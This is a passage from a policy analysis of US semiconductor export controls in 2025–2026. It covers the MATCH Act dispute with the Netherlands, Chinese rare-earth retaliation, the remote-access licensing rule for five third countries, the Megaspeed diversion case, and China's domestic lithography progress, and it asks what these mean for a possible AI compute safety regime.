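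Faisal describes the servicing rule as a concession because it replaces an outright ban with a requirement to get permission. How much it concedes depends on how BIS reviews applications. A Senate text already required a licence but directed officials to refuse it. The April and June House texts are only slightly softer, because the agencies must certify each year that servicing applications face the same standard as equipment sales, which is a presumption of denial.

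On 6 December 2026 the MATCH Act was not yet law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) had reported in July that it would join the Senate's defence bill along with two other chip measures. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal calls Scott the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Its place in the bill was still uncertain, however. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers the MATCH Act too broad and thinks amendments could delay it until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). If the president signed it on 31 December with the 150-day deadline, allies would have until 30 May 2027.

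### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 it has required licences for some DUV machines too. Its main objection to the MATCH Act, the foreign ministry told Politico, is that each country should set its own export rules. The ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerdsma, and the prime minister, Jetten, promised to do everything in their power to stop the bill, and Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington in December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also argued that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

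IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) lists the economic risk to ASML alongside sovereignty among the Dutch government's reasons for rejecting the act, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Published figures for ASML's dependence on China vary because they refer to different years. China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, and ASML has told investors to expect about 20% in 2026. ASML therefore has less to lose than it did a year earlier, but a fifth of its revenue is still a lot to give up to comply with a foreign law.

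Supporters of the bill reply that uneven controls leave a gap. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, says the bill would close it, and Rep. Goodlander's office's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* says it would create a "level playing field" for American and allied companies. This argument is persuasive where products compete. If Lam may not sell an etching machine to a Chinese factory but Tokyo Electron may, Lam loses the sale and the factory still gets its machine. The commercial part of the argument fails for advanced lithography, because ASML has no American competitor. The security part still applies, since Chinese factories depend on ASML's engineers to keep their DUV machines working.

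Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, who has an obvious interest in the matter, argues that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion about servicing, arguing that China's own advanced DUV machines are not ready for production and that continued American and allied servicing speeds up their progress.

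Chiu also thinks the United States could restrict servicing without a new law. The House texts point to one possible route, a regulation called General Prohibition 10. It forbids anyone to service or otherwise deal with an item under US jurisdiction while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. If the powers already exist, the MATCH Act would mainly take away the administration's choice about when to use them against an ally.

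The dispute is a good test of the three degrees of consent. The Netherlands cooperates in keeping advanced chipmaking out of China, and runs its own licensing system for that purpose, but it does not accept American authority over Dutch exports. The MATCH Act would let the United States drop its own controls for any ally that adopted equivalent ones. The agencies would have to restore those controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. The Dutch government would therefore still issue licences, but it would lose most of its freedom to decide which ones to grant.

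Washington could probably stop ASML from selling to China even if the Dutch government only acquiesced, but it would lose Dutch help with enforcement. Dutch officials inspect shipments, question employees and share intelligence, and no American regulation can make them do this well. BIS has very few officers stationed abroad and generally needs the host government's agreement to check how a foreign buyer uses the goods it bought.

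### Retaliation

China can punish the supplier states by withholding materials and parts they need. Its strongest position is in rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within about two months, shortages of small car parts led Ford to stop work at a plant in Chicago for a week and Suzuki to halt production of a car in Japan.

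China went further in October 2025 with a rule that closely resembled the FDPR. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export products made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of the products' value. A $10,000 product containing $10 worth of Chinese rare earths would have needed a licence. Officials would have reviewed sales for the most advanced chips case by case. China probably could not have enforced this threshold across global supply chains, but a manufacturer that ignored it would have risked losing its supply of magnets.

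The announcement came ten days after BIS had extended its own controls with the affiliates rule. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Before the rule, a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule automatically applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations, which brought in thousands of firms at once, many of them outside China.

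One of those firms was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that car companies buy in large numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. On 30 September 2025, a day after BIS issued the affiliates rule, the Dutch government used a Cold War law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. It cited failures in how Nexperia's chief executive ran the company and denied acting under American pressure. But court papers showed that US officials had earlier told their Dutch counterparts that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions.

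China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. The company packaged about 70% of its chips in China, so it could not easily turn wafers from its European factories into finished parts. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, which had no part in the dispute. China began allowing exports for civilian use in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order soon afterwards. Nexperia's chips cost a few cents each and have nothing to do with AI, but blocking them gave China more leverage over the Netherlands in a few weeks than the Netherlands would gain over China by slowly cutting sales of DUV machines.

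The United States and China agreed a truce at the end of October 2025. China suspended its October rules for a year but kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) has since extended this suspension to 10 January 2027. In response, China gave two more months' relief to 16 American organisations that it had barred from buying certain goods, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as extra time for the truce, but two months is much shorter than the original year.

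The affiliates rule is the clearest case of retaliation limiting the FDPR's reach. BIS had the legal power to enforce the rule, and foreign companies had begun to comply. Washington gave it up for at least fourteen months because retaliation threatened too much of its rare earth supply. A regime that had to keep its rules in force for decades could not often make such concessions.

Third countries are in a much weaker position than China. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing and hosts the largest plant outside China for separating rare earths. If it closed those plants, chipmakers would face delays, but Malaysia would lose jobs and investment at once, and the companies could move much of the work elsewhere within a few years. Brazil has some of the largest known reserves of rare earths but produces little so far, and the reserves give it no leverage until someone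 builds the mines and refineries to exploit them.

Ukraine's experience suggests that supplying a small input gives a country only brief leverage. Before the Russian invasion in 2022, two Ukrainian companies supplied about half the world's chip-grade neon, a gas that DUV lasers require. Both stopped production that March and prices soared, but chipmakers avoided major shutdowns by using stockpiles, recycling and other suppliers. Ukraine was not trying to coerce anyone, and a government that made its threat jointly with other countries might do better. Most third countries acting alone would run short of chips before chip suppliers ran short of whatever those countries withheld.

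### The suppliers' own will

The claim that supply chokepoints are sufficient assumes that supplier states want to keep enforcing their controls. American policy on Nvidia's H200, an AI processor one generation behind its Blackwell chips, shows how quickly that can change. Until early 2026, BIS by default refused licences to sell the H200 to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. In January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review for chips of roughly that class. Sellers had to show that the exports would not cause shortages for American customers, have the chips independently tested in the United States, and limit shipments to China to half of what they sold at home.

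The United States has the most control over the supply chain, and it decided to use less of that control even though no ally had defected, no smuggler had found a new route and no Chinese company had built an equal chip. It made the change through one announcement and one regulation, without a vote in Congress.

Allies had good reason to notice that Washington was treating its own exporters more leniently than theirs. In 2026 the United States was allowing case-by-case sales of AI processors to China while Congress prepared to make the Netherlands tighten its controls on chipmaking machines. Chow describes the three bills in the defence package as Congress's attempt to tighten restrictions while the administration was loosening some of them. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences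 for other advanced chips. Legislation would make American policy steadier, though a later Congress could repeal it, and the April and June texts of the MATCH Act would expire after five years.

Companies influence these decisions too. Faisal reports that Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied in 2025 to remove an earlier chip measure from the defence bill. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the latest quarter. Permission to sell did not produce a lasting trade in H200s, which shows that the buyer's government and companies also affect whether sales happen.

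The H200 decision is worrying for a safety regime because export controls serve the national interest of the state that imposes them, and that state can relax them when its view of that interest changes. If the rule were meant to keep dangerous AI systems from being trained anywhere, every other country would need some assurance that the United States would not make exceptions for a share of the revenue.

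### Consent from suppliers and consent from third countries

Supplier states control the sale of new machines and chips, while third countries control resale and inspection on their own territory, so neither group's consent can fully replace the other's. If the Netherlands and Japan sold China everything it wanted, full cooperation from Malaysia and Brazil would not stop Chinese factories from making AI chips.

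The two kinds of consent can still partly replace each other. Suppliers who doubt a country's enforcement can send it fewer chips, which leaves less to inspect. They can also sell more freely to a country whose authorities check the buyers. Limiting supply works as a substitute mainly before chips ship, so it becomes less useful as more chips are installed abroad.

American policy already treats the two groups differently. The MATCH Act would give allies months to negotiate and a chance to run equivalent controls themselves. A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), imposes licence requirements on five third countries and threatens import restrictions against those that tolerate evasion. The United States bargains with the Netherlands because it needs ASML and Dutch officials. It has less to lose by threatening Malaysia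 or Brazil because neither has a comparable chokepoint.

The case for doing without third-country consent is therefore strongest for denying new goods, but even that denial depends on a handful of governments that can refuse, bargain or change their minds. For sales by large companies with much to lose, the FDPR lets Washington rely on those governments' acquiescence rather than their cooperation. Using it this way risks making them less willing to cooperate. Any global regime would need help from Dutch and Japanese officials for decades, and the MATCH Act would show them that the United States respects their export laws only while those laws match its own.

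## Controlling chips after they reach a third country

American export law still applies to an AI chip after a foreign company has bought it, however many times the chip is resold. If a data-centre operator in Malaysia buys Nvidia processors and later sells them to a company in Thailand, the second sale is a re-export and can need an American licence, just as the original sale did. A sale to another Malaysian company, or a switch to a new use in the same building, counts as an in-country transfer and can also need a licence.

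Delivery does change who can find out what happens to the chip. Before delivery, a few large companies hold the order and shipping records, and they have strong reasons to share them with the US government. Afterwards, Malaysian customs holds the records of what left the country, a Malaysian register lists company owners, and only the Malaysian authorities can force entry to the building. US officials have to ask Malaysia for the records or for access. Nvidia can question its customer and refuse the next order, and chips that report their own location may one day help, but neither would get inspectors into the server room.

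### From country caps to case-by-case licences

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including all the main supplier states, could buy advanced chips with few limits. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, was in a middle tier, with a cap on how many it could buy.

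The rule expressed its caps in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that also appears in the current rule:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The cap for a middle-tier country was about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Companies could get more by meeting American security standards. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the aim was to give the largest clusters to buyers and countries that accept certain safeguards. Small orders were exempt from the cap, but exporters had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before any such shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, according to a summary on JD Supra.

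A cap needs little help from the buyer's government, because officials can count chips as suppliers sell them. It also limits the damage from diversion, since a country cannot pass on more chips than it receives. But the middle tier held well over a hundred countries, several of them close American partners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that partners and allies protested along with the industry. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, just before companies had to start complying with most of it. A new president and Nvidia's lobbying might have ended the rule anyway, so nobody can tell how much the foreign protests mattered. Even so, the United States abandoned the version of its policy that depended least on other countries' consent, partly because those countries disliked it.

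BIS did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule for another 18 months, which left the law unclear. Since November 2023, companies based in China had needed a licence for advanced chips even when they bought them for use elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations, and exporters were unsure whether it had lapsed along with the rest of the rule. Holland & Knight (2026) report that a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, added to the confusion, although the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

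On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that the licence requirement still applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence to buy advanced processors for a data centre in Malaysia.

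The guidance was much more lenient about chips that had already arrived. Data centres that had received chips without a valid licence did not have to stop using or servicing them until BIS gave further notice (Hogan Lovells, 2026). This leniency may have been reasonable, since some buyers had probably misread confusing rules. It is also consistent with the limits on what BIS could enforce alone. BIS could stop the next shipment on its own authority, but it would have needed Malaysian officials to remove processors from a data centre in Malaysia.

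### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced this patchwork with a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes export rules itself.

Under one part of the rule, anyone who sends advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or transfers them within those countries, now needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the five have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent need no licence if the exporter reports the shipment.

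That exemption makes the United States less dependent on the host government. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Over time, more of the chips in these countries are likely to belong to firms that American courts can order to hand over records. The host government keeps the investment but loses some of its chance to build up local firms, and it gets no exemption for its own purchases. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) lists the Brazilian federal government's planned purchase of a supercomputer among the projects the rule could affect.

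Another part deals with remote access, meaning the rental of computing power in a data centre abroad, which earlier American controls had not covered. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a processor could therefore rent the same processor in Malaysia.

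The new rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to a company from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Under export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by asking no questions. BIS decides applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shops or posts for social media, need no licence.

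A Malaysian operator that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese AI developer would need no licence, because the chips total about 7.9 million TPP. If the developer also rents 300 H100s at a second site, and the operator has networked the two sites to work as one, the total rises to about 12.7 million TPP and the operator would need a licence. The requirement applies even if the operator bought all 800 chips lawfully for another purpose and took on the Chinese customer later. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

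This threshold would be very hard to police from outside. Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but that is 13 times the threshold. Even for a larger site, a satellite image doesn't show who rents which machines. The operator's contracts and usage logs would show this, but they are in the host country, whose government decides whether anyone can seize them.

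The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in some countries to have advanced processors made at foreign factories without American review. This part works through the factories and packaging firms, which need American technology, so it depends much less on the designers' governments.

BIS warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may restrict imports from them, require more licences, or lower their status in the export control system, and it may blacklist the companies involved. Threatening governments as well as companies would make little sense if American officials could police the rule without those governments' help.

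### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based cloud computing company with subsidiaries elsewhere in the region. Press reports in October 2025 revealed that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the chip controls, and Singapore's police confirmed their own investigation. The case became a major scandal in November 2026. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports an allegation that Megaspeed funnelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. Reports that month also described ties between the company and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but those ties do not show where the chips went.

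If each processor cost $40,000, including its share of the server, $7.5 billion would buy nearly 190,000 processors, or slightly under 1% of the world's leading AI chips. A leak of that size might be acceptable under an export control, but that many processors in one place would be enough for the kind of very large training run that a safety regime would have to prevent.

Whether the alleged conduct was illegal depends on facts that can't be inferred from the total. Shipping the processors to China without a licence would have been illegal throughout. Until November 2026, the controls did not cover renting them to Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia, according to BIS's long-standing advice. Morrison Foerster note, however, that the new rule's claims about the legality of some earlier rentals are contestable. If Megaspeed's ultimate owner were Chinese, the company would have needed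 a licence to buy the chips at all. Investigators therefore need to know where the machines are, who uses them and who owns the company, and most of that evidence is in Southeast Asia.

Part of the search took place in Jakarta in early 2026. The FBI asked Indonesia to trace Nvidia chips that Megaspeed had bought, and police raided the company's local subsidiary, which worked out of another data-centre firm's office. They found empty server racks and no processors, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). *Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at US request* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives the same account, but *Mabes Polri-FBI Geledah Kantor Megaspeed di Jakarta, dalami Dugaan Penyelundupan Chip Nvidia* (Yunizar, 2026) describes a joint search by the police and the FBI. Either way, American agents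 could not have searched the premises on their own authority.

The raid is good evidence that the processors were not at that site on that day. It is weaker evidence that Megaspeed never installed them there, since someone could have removed them. It is not evidence of where they went, and they could have been in China or running in another Southeast Asian data centre.

*Megaspeed Masuk Daftar Hitam AS* (Ginanjar, 2026) reports that the United States added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, later in November. To list a company, the government needs reasonable cause to believe that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests, a far lower standard than for a criminal conviction. The listing is therefore an official accusation that has immediate commercial effects without a court's approval.

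The United States did not need anyone's permission to list Megaspeed, and the listing should stop the company from buying more American chips. But it came more than a year after the investigation became public, and it does not recover any of the chips the company already bought. If Indonesia had turned down the FBI's request, the United States could still have listed the company, but without knowing that the racks in Jakarta were empty.

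### How the five governments responded

None of the five governments openly refused to go along with the new rule in the days after BIS announced it. They differed mainly in how much help they offered.

Singapore gave the fullest answer. Two ministries said in a joint statement the next morning that they were studying the details. The government added that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said that Singapore and the United States would keep lines of communication open on the investigations into Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026). Singapore's own inquiry into Megaspeed continues (Stan, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, 2026).

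In return, Teo asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026), and by 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for it (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). Singapore is cooperating with the US but has not fully accepted its controls. In February 2025 a Singaporean minister told parliament that the country has no obligation to enforce other states' unilateral export controls. That month, prosecutors charged three men under Singapore's own fraud law over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

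Malaysia had acted before the rule came out. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips. On 13 November 2026, three days before BIS announced the rule, its trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia and, if so, whether they had done so legally. The United States most needs this kind of practical cooperation, because customs records can show whether the chips left.

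Indonesia's government said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect data centres. That response alone would be acquiescence, but the police raid earlier in the year was clearly cooperation. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the government was prepared for the rule and would examine data-centre companies more closely. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment," she said. Ang's report includes no Thai raid or customs check, so her statement is a promise of cooperation.

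Brazil has been the most reserved. President Lula's government was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Brazil is acquiescing for now, but could easily start to protest. Lucas (2026), in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*, points out that no other Latin American country is on the list, which gives Brazilian politicians an obvious grievance. Brazil also passed a law in 2025 that lets it retaliate against unilateral trade measures. But the government has been offering tax breaks to attract data centres, and Queiroz stresses that the rule requires licences and leaves room for sales to continue.

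| Country | Response by late November 2026 | Degree of consent |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Own investigation, talks with Washington, request for trusted access | Cooperation |
| Malaysia | Customs checks on re-exported chips | Cooperation |
| Indonesia | Police raid early in the year; review of the rule | Cooperation on Megaspeed, acquiescence to the rule |
| Thailand | Promise to examine data centres more closely | Acquiescence, with cooperation promised |
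| Brazil | Assessment of the impact | Acquiescence |

No government in the table said that the United States had a right to impose the rule. Singapore came closest when it disapproved of breaking other countries' laws, but it gave a self-interested reason, its international reputation.

### Does quick compliance make consent unnecessary?

These responses give the sufficiency claim some support. The United States imposed licence requirements on five countries without their agreement, and within days one was talking to US officials about better access and another was promising stricter checks. The five countries have about 600 million inhabitants, and they could not offer their data-centre companies an equally good source of chips. If governments cooperate this quickly, a regime may not need their consent beforehand.

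But the same events show how much the United States relied on these countries' governments. Indonesian police entered the building in Jakarta. Malaysian customs officers have the re-export records, and Singapore's investigators can question the company's staff and examine its accounts. American officials could not do any of this from Washington, even if they completely controlled Nvidia's sales.

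These two readings conflict less than they seem, because they concern different degrees of consent. The responses are fairly good evidence that supplier states do not need acceptance and can impose a licensing rule on countries that merely acquiesce. They do not show that a regime can work without cooperation, because pressure on Malaysia is useful only if Malaysian officials then act.

That is enough to refute the strong form of the sufficiency claim for diversion and remote access. The weak form still holds if suppliers can reliably obtain cooperation by threatening to withhold chips. The five governments' statements are weak evidence for this, because promises are easy to make and the rule had been in force for less than three weeks in early December. Indonesia's raid is better evidence because the police actually carried it out, but it happened months before the new threat.

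### Can fear of losing access produce lasting cooperation?

An earlier American threat worked quickly on China but not on Russia. In October 2022 the United States announced that it might tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevented end-use checks, which are visits by officials to confirm that a buyer has the goods and is using them as promised (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). China's commerce ministry then allowed a number of delayed checks, and in December BIS removed about 25 Chinese organisations from its list of buyers it could not verify. Russia kept blocking checks, and BIS moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List. China still had a great deal of American trade to protect, while Russia had little left because it was already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine.

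So a threat works best on a country that depends on the supplier, but dependence is not enough. The government must also believe that its cooperation will make a difference to how the supplier treats it. Let *V* be the value of access to chips, *a* the chance of losing that access if the government is lax, *b* the chance of losing it even if the government is diligent, and *C* the cost of diligence in police time and lost business. Fear alone gives the government a reason to be diligent only if

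*V* × (*a* − *b*) > *C*

Suppose access to chips is worth $10 billion to a government and diligence costs $1 billion. If diligence cuts the risk of losing access from 60% to 20%, it is worth $4 billion and the government should cooperate. If it cuts the risk only to 55%, it is worth $500 million and the government should not pay for it, even though the initial risk is the same.

American policy has been weak on this point. Indonesia had raided Megaspeed's subsidiary at the FBI's request, Malaysia had introduced export permits, and Singapore had brought charges, yet all three ended up on the same list as Brazil. They may have avoided something worse, and BIS could still reward them by approving their licences quickly. Singapore's talks about trusted access will be an early test. If nothing comes of them, other governments will have less reason to help the next time the FBI asks. The exemption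 for American-owned companies could also weaken the threat, because a government has less to lose by being lax if most data centres in its country can get chips whatever it does. *V* would also fall if a country could buy good enough chips from China instead.

The United States would also find it difficult to tell a diligent government from a lax one. Hurd's argument that coercion needs expensive surveillance applies especially strongly here, because the government under pressure controls much of the information American officials would need. For example, they need Malaysian customs records to judge whether Malaysian customs officers are doing their job. Trade statistics offer a partial check, since chips that Taiwan records as exports to Malaysia should appear in Malaysia's import records. Nvidia can also compare its sales with the sites its customers declare. Neither check would reveal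 a data centre customer who rents more computing power than the threshold allows.

The deadline of 17 February 2027 should provide some better evidence. By then, every operator that already rents significant computing power to Chinese companies must have a licence. If many Malaysian and Singaporean operators apply, fear of losing future chips is probably influencing the companies directly. If hardly any do, BIS will have to find out whether they dropped their Chinese customers or kept serving them without a licence, which will again require help from the local authorities.

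## Whether denial drove China's chip programme

China is the target of the present controls, not a third country, but it provides most of the evidence on how denial affects a country's efforts to build its own chip industry because no third country has faced a comparable refusal to sell. China now makes AI processors, has begun producing its own DUV lithography machines and has built an EUV prototype. Critics of the controls often cite these achievements as proof that denial backfires. Whether they are right depends on how much of this effort China would have made without the controls.

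The evidence is indirect because nobody can observe a China that was free to buy whatever it wanted. It comes from the dates of the Chinese programmes, the machines Chinese factories use, and comparisons between restricted companies and similar unrestricted ones.

### What China planned before the controls

China launched its main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014. A year later it announced Made in China 2025, an industrial plan under which domestic firms were to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025. A 2015 roadmap for the plan, published in part by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, set targets of 2025 for making immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, and 2030 for EUV machines. The Netherlands had not blocked any EUV sales in 2015.

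Just over half of the Big Fund's money also predates the American controls of October 2022. Its rounds in 2014 and 2019 came to about $52 billion, and a later one added $48 billion. The committee counts another $73 billion of direct state funding between 2014 and 2021.

However, US denial began before the broad controls of October 2022. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018, the year it cut off ZTE, and it put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. China's secret EUV project dates from about 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). That year China also began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Both efforts may well have been responses to this earlier denial.

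China's progress in lithography so far is close to the 2015 schedule. It began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026, about a year late (Li 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). People close to the EUV project told Reuters that 2030 was a realistic date for working chips. Chinese chip plans usually slip badly. Domestic firms supplied only about 30% of the country's chips in 2025, less than half the target. So although the lithography dates alone suggest that denial did not speed up either machine, it may have kept lithography near a schedule that engineers would otherwise have missed by many years.

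### What changed among Chinese buyers

The clearest change after 2022 was that Chinese factories became more willing to buy domestic products. The government had urged them to do so for decades, with disappointing results, because foreign products were better. A factory manager who installs an unproven etching machine risks ruining months of production. But relying on foreign suppliers also became risky once they might stop selling to China.

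The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls' most important effect was to bring customers' demand into line with what Chinese toolmakers planned to sell. Toolmakers need customers because they improve their machines by seeing them fail on a real production line.

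Sales figures support the argument. Chinese toolmakers had 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, and CSIS reports a rise from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. The House Select Committee gives 6% for 2020 and 14% for 2023. The two series probably count different things, since a jump from 14% to 25% in one year would be extraordinary, but both show fast growth. The domestic share has reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. Most of these gains are probably in equipment for older kinds of chip, which the controls largely left alone. Chinese buyers were therefore responding to restrictions they feared as well as to existing ones.

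The government also forced the change. New chip factories must now use a minimum share of domestic equipment to get a construction permit, according to a TrendForce analyst in Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026). Beijing might have introduced such a rule without foreign controls, but factories would have had much more reason to resist it.

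Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five largest foreign toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Domestic and foreign suppliers could both grow because China was building factories quickly and stockpiling machines that it might not be able to buy later. These stockpiles mattered more for AI chips than anything China had built itself.

### How older machines print near-frontier chips

The finest repeating pattern of lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows a simple formula:

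line width = *k* × wavelength ÷ *NA*

*NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor *k* depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion machine holds a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises *NA* to 1.35. With 193-nanometre light, the limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has an *NA* of 0.33 and a limit of about 10 nanometres.

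A factory can get below 36 nanometres by splitting one pattern across several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. Suppose the pattern has lines 20 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width. The first exposure prints every other line, which leaves enough space between them for the machine to print them clearly. The second, shifted by 40 nanometres, fills in the missing lines. Four exposures can produce an even finer pattern. Each exposure has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres, and each adds etching and cleaning that can damage the wafer.

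*The Lithography Loophole*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, describes the extra work of making chips without EUV. A 7-nanometre processor ("7-nanometre" names a generation of chips, not a measurement) goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a factory without EUV has to repeat the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times. AEI estimates that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

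China's cost disadvantage grows with each generation of chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 and has been developing a 5-nanometre process. AEI cites estimates that the newer process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20% of the chips it produces work. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80%, a working chip from SMIC costs nearly six times as much as one from TSMC (1.45 × 80 ÷ 20 = 5.8). Few commercial customers would pay that, but a government that cannot buy the chips elsewhere might.

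Almost all the machines doing this work came from ASML. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that China stockpiled before restrictions took effect, rather than to a domestic breakthrough. Many later purchases were also legal, because the rules ban sales of only the most advanced immersion machines to the whole country and restrict others only for named companies. China bought about 70% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2024, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025). The machines need maintenance about every six months, often by ASML, and the think tank's sources expected that without it the fleet would deteriorate sharply within a year.

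### How many AI chips China can make

AEI bases its estimate of Chinese capacity on machine deliveries. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, of which Chinese customers probably received about 90. A machine running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour could make 2.4 million exposures a year. AEI concludes that these 90 machines could support several million 7-nanometre-class wafers a year. It also concludes that China's whole fleet of several hundred machines can almost certainly print 1.6 million processor dies (single pieces of processor silicon before packaging) in 2026.

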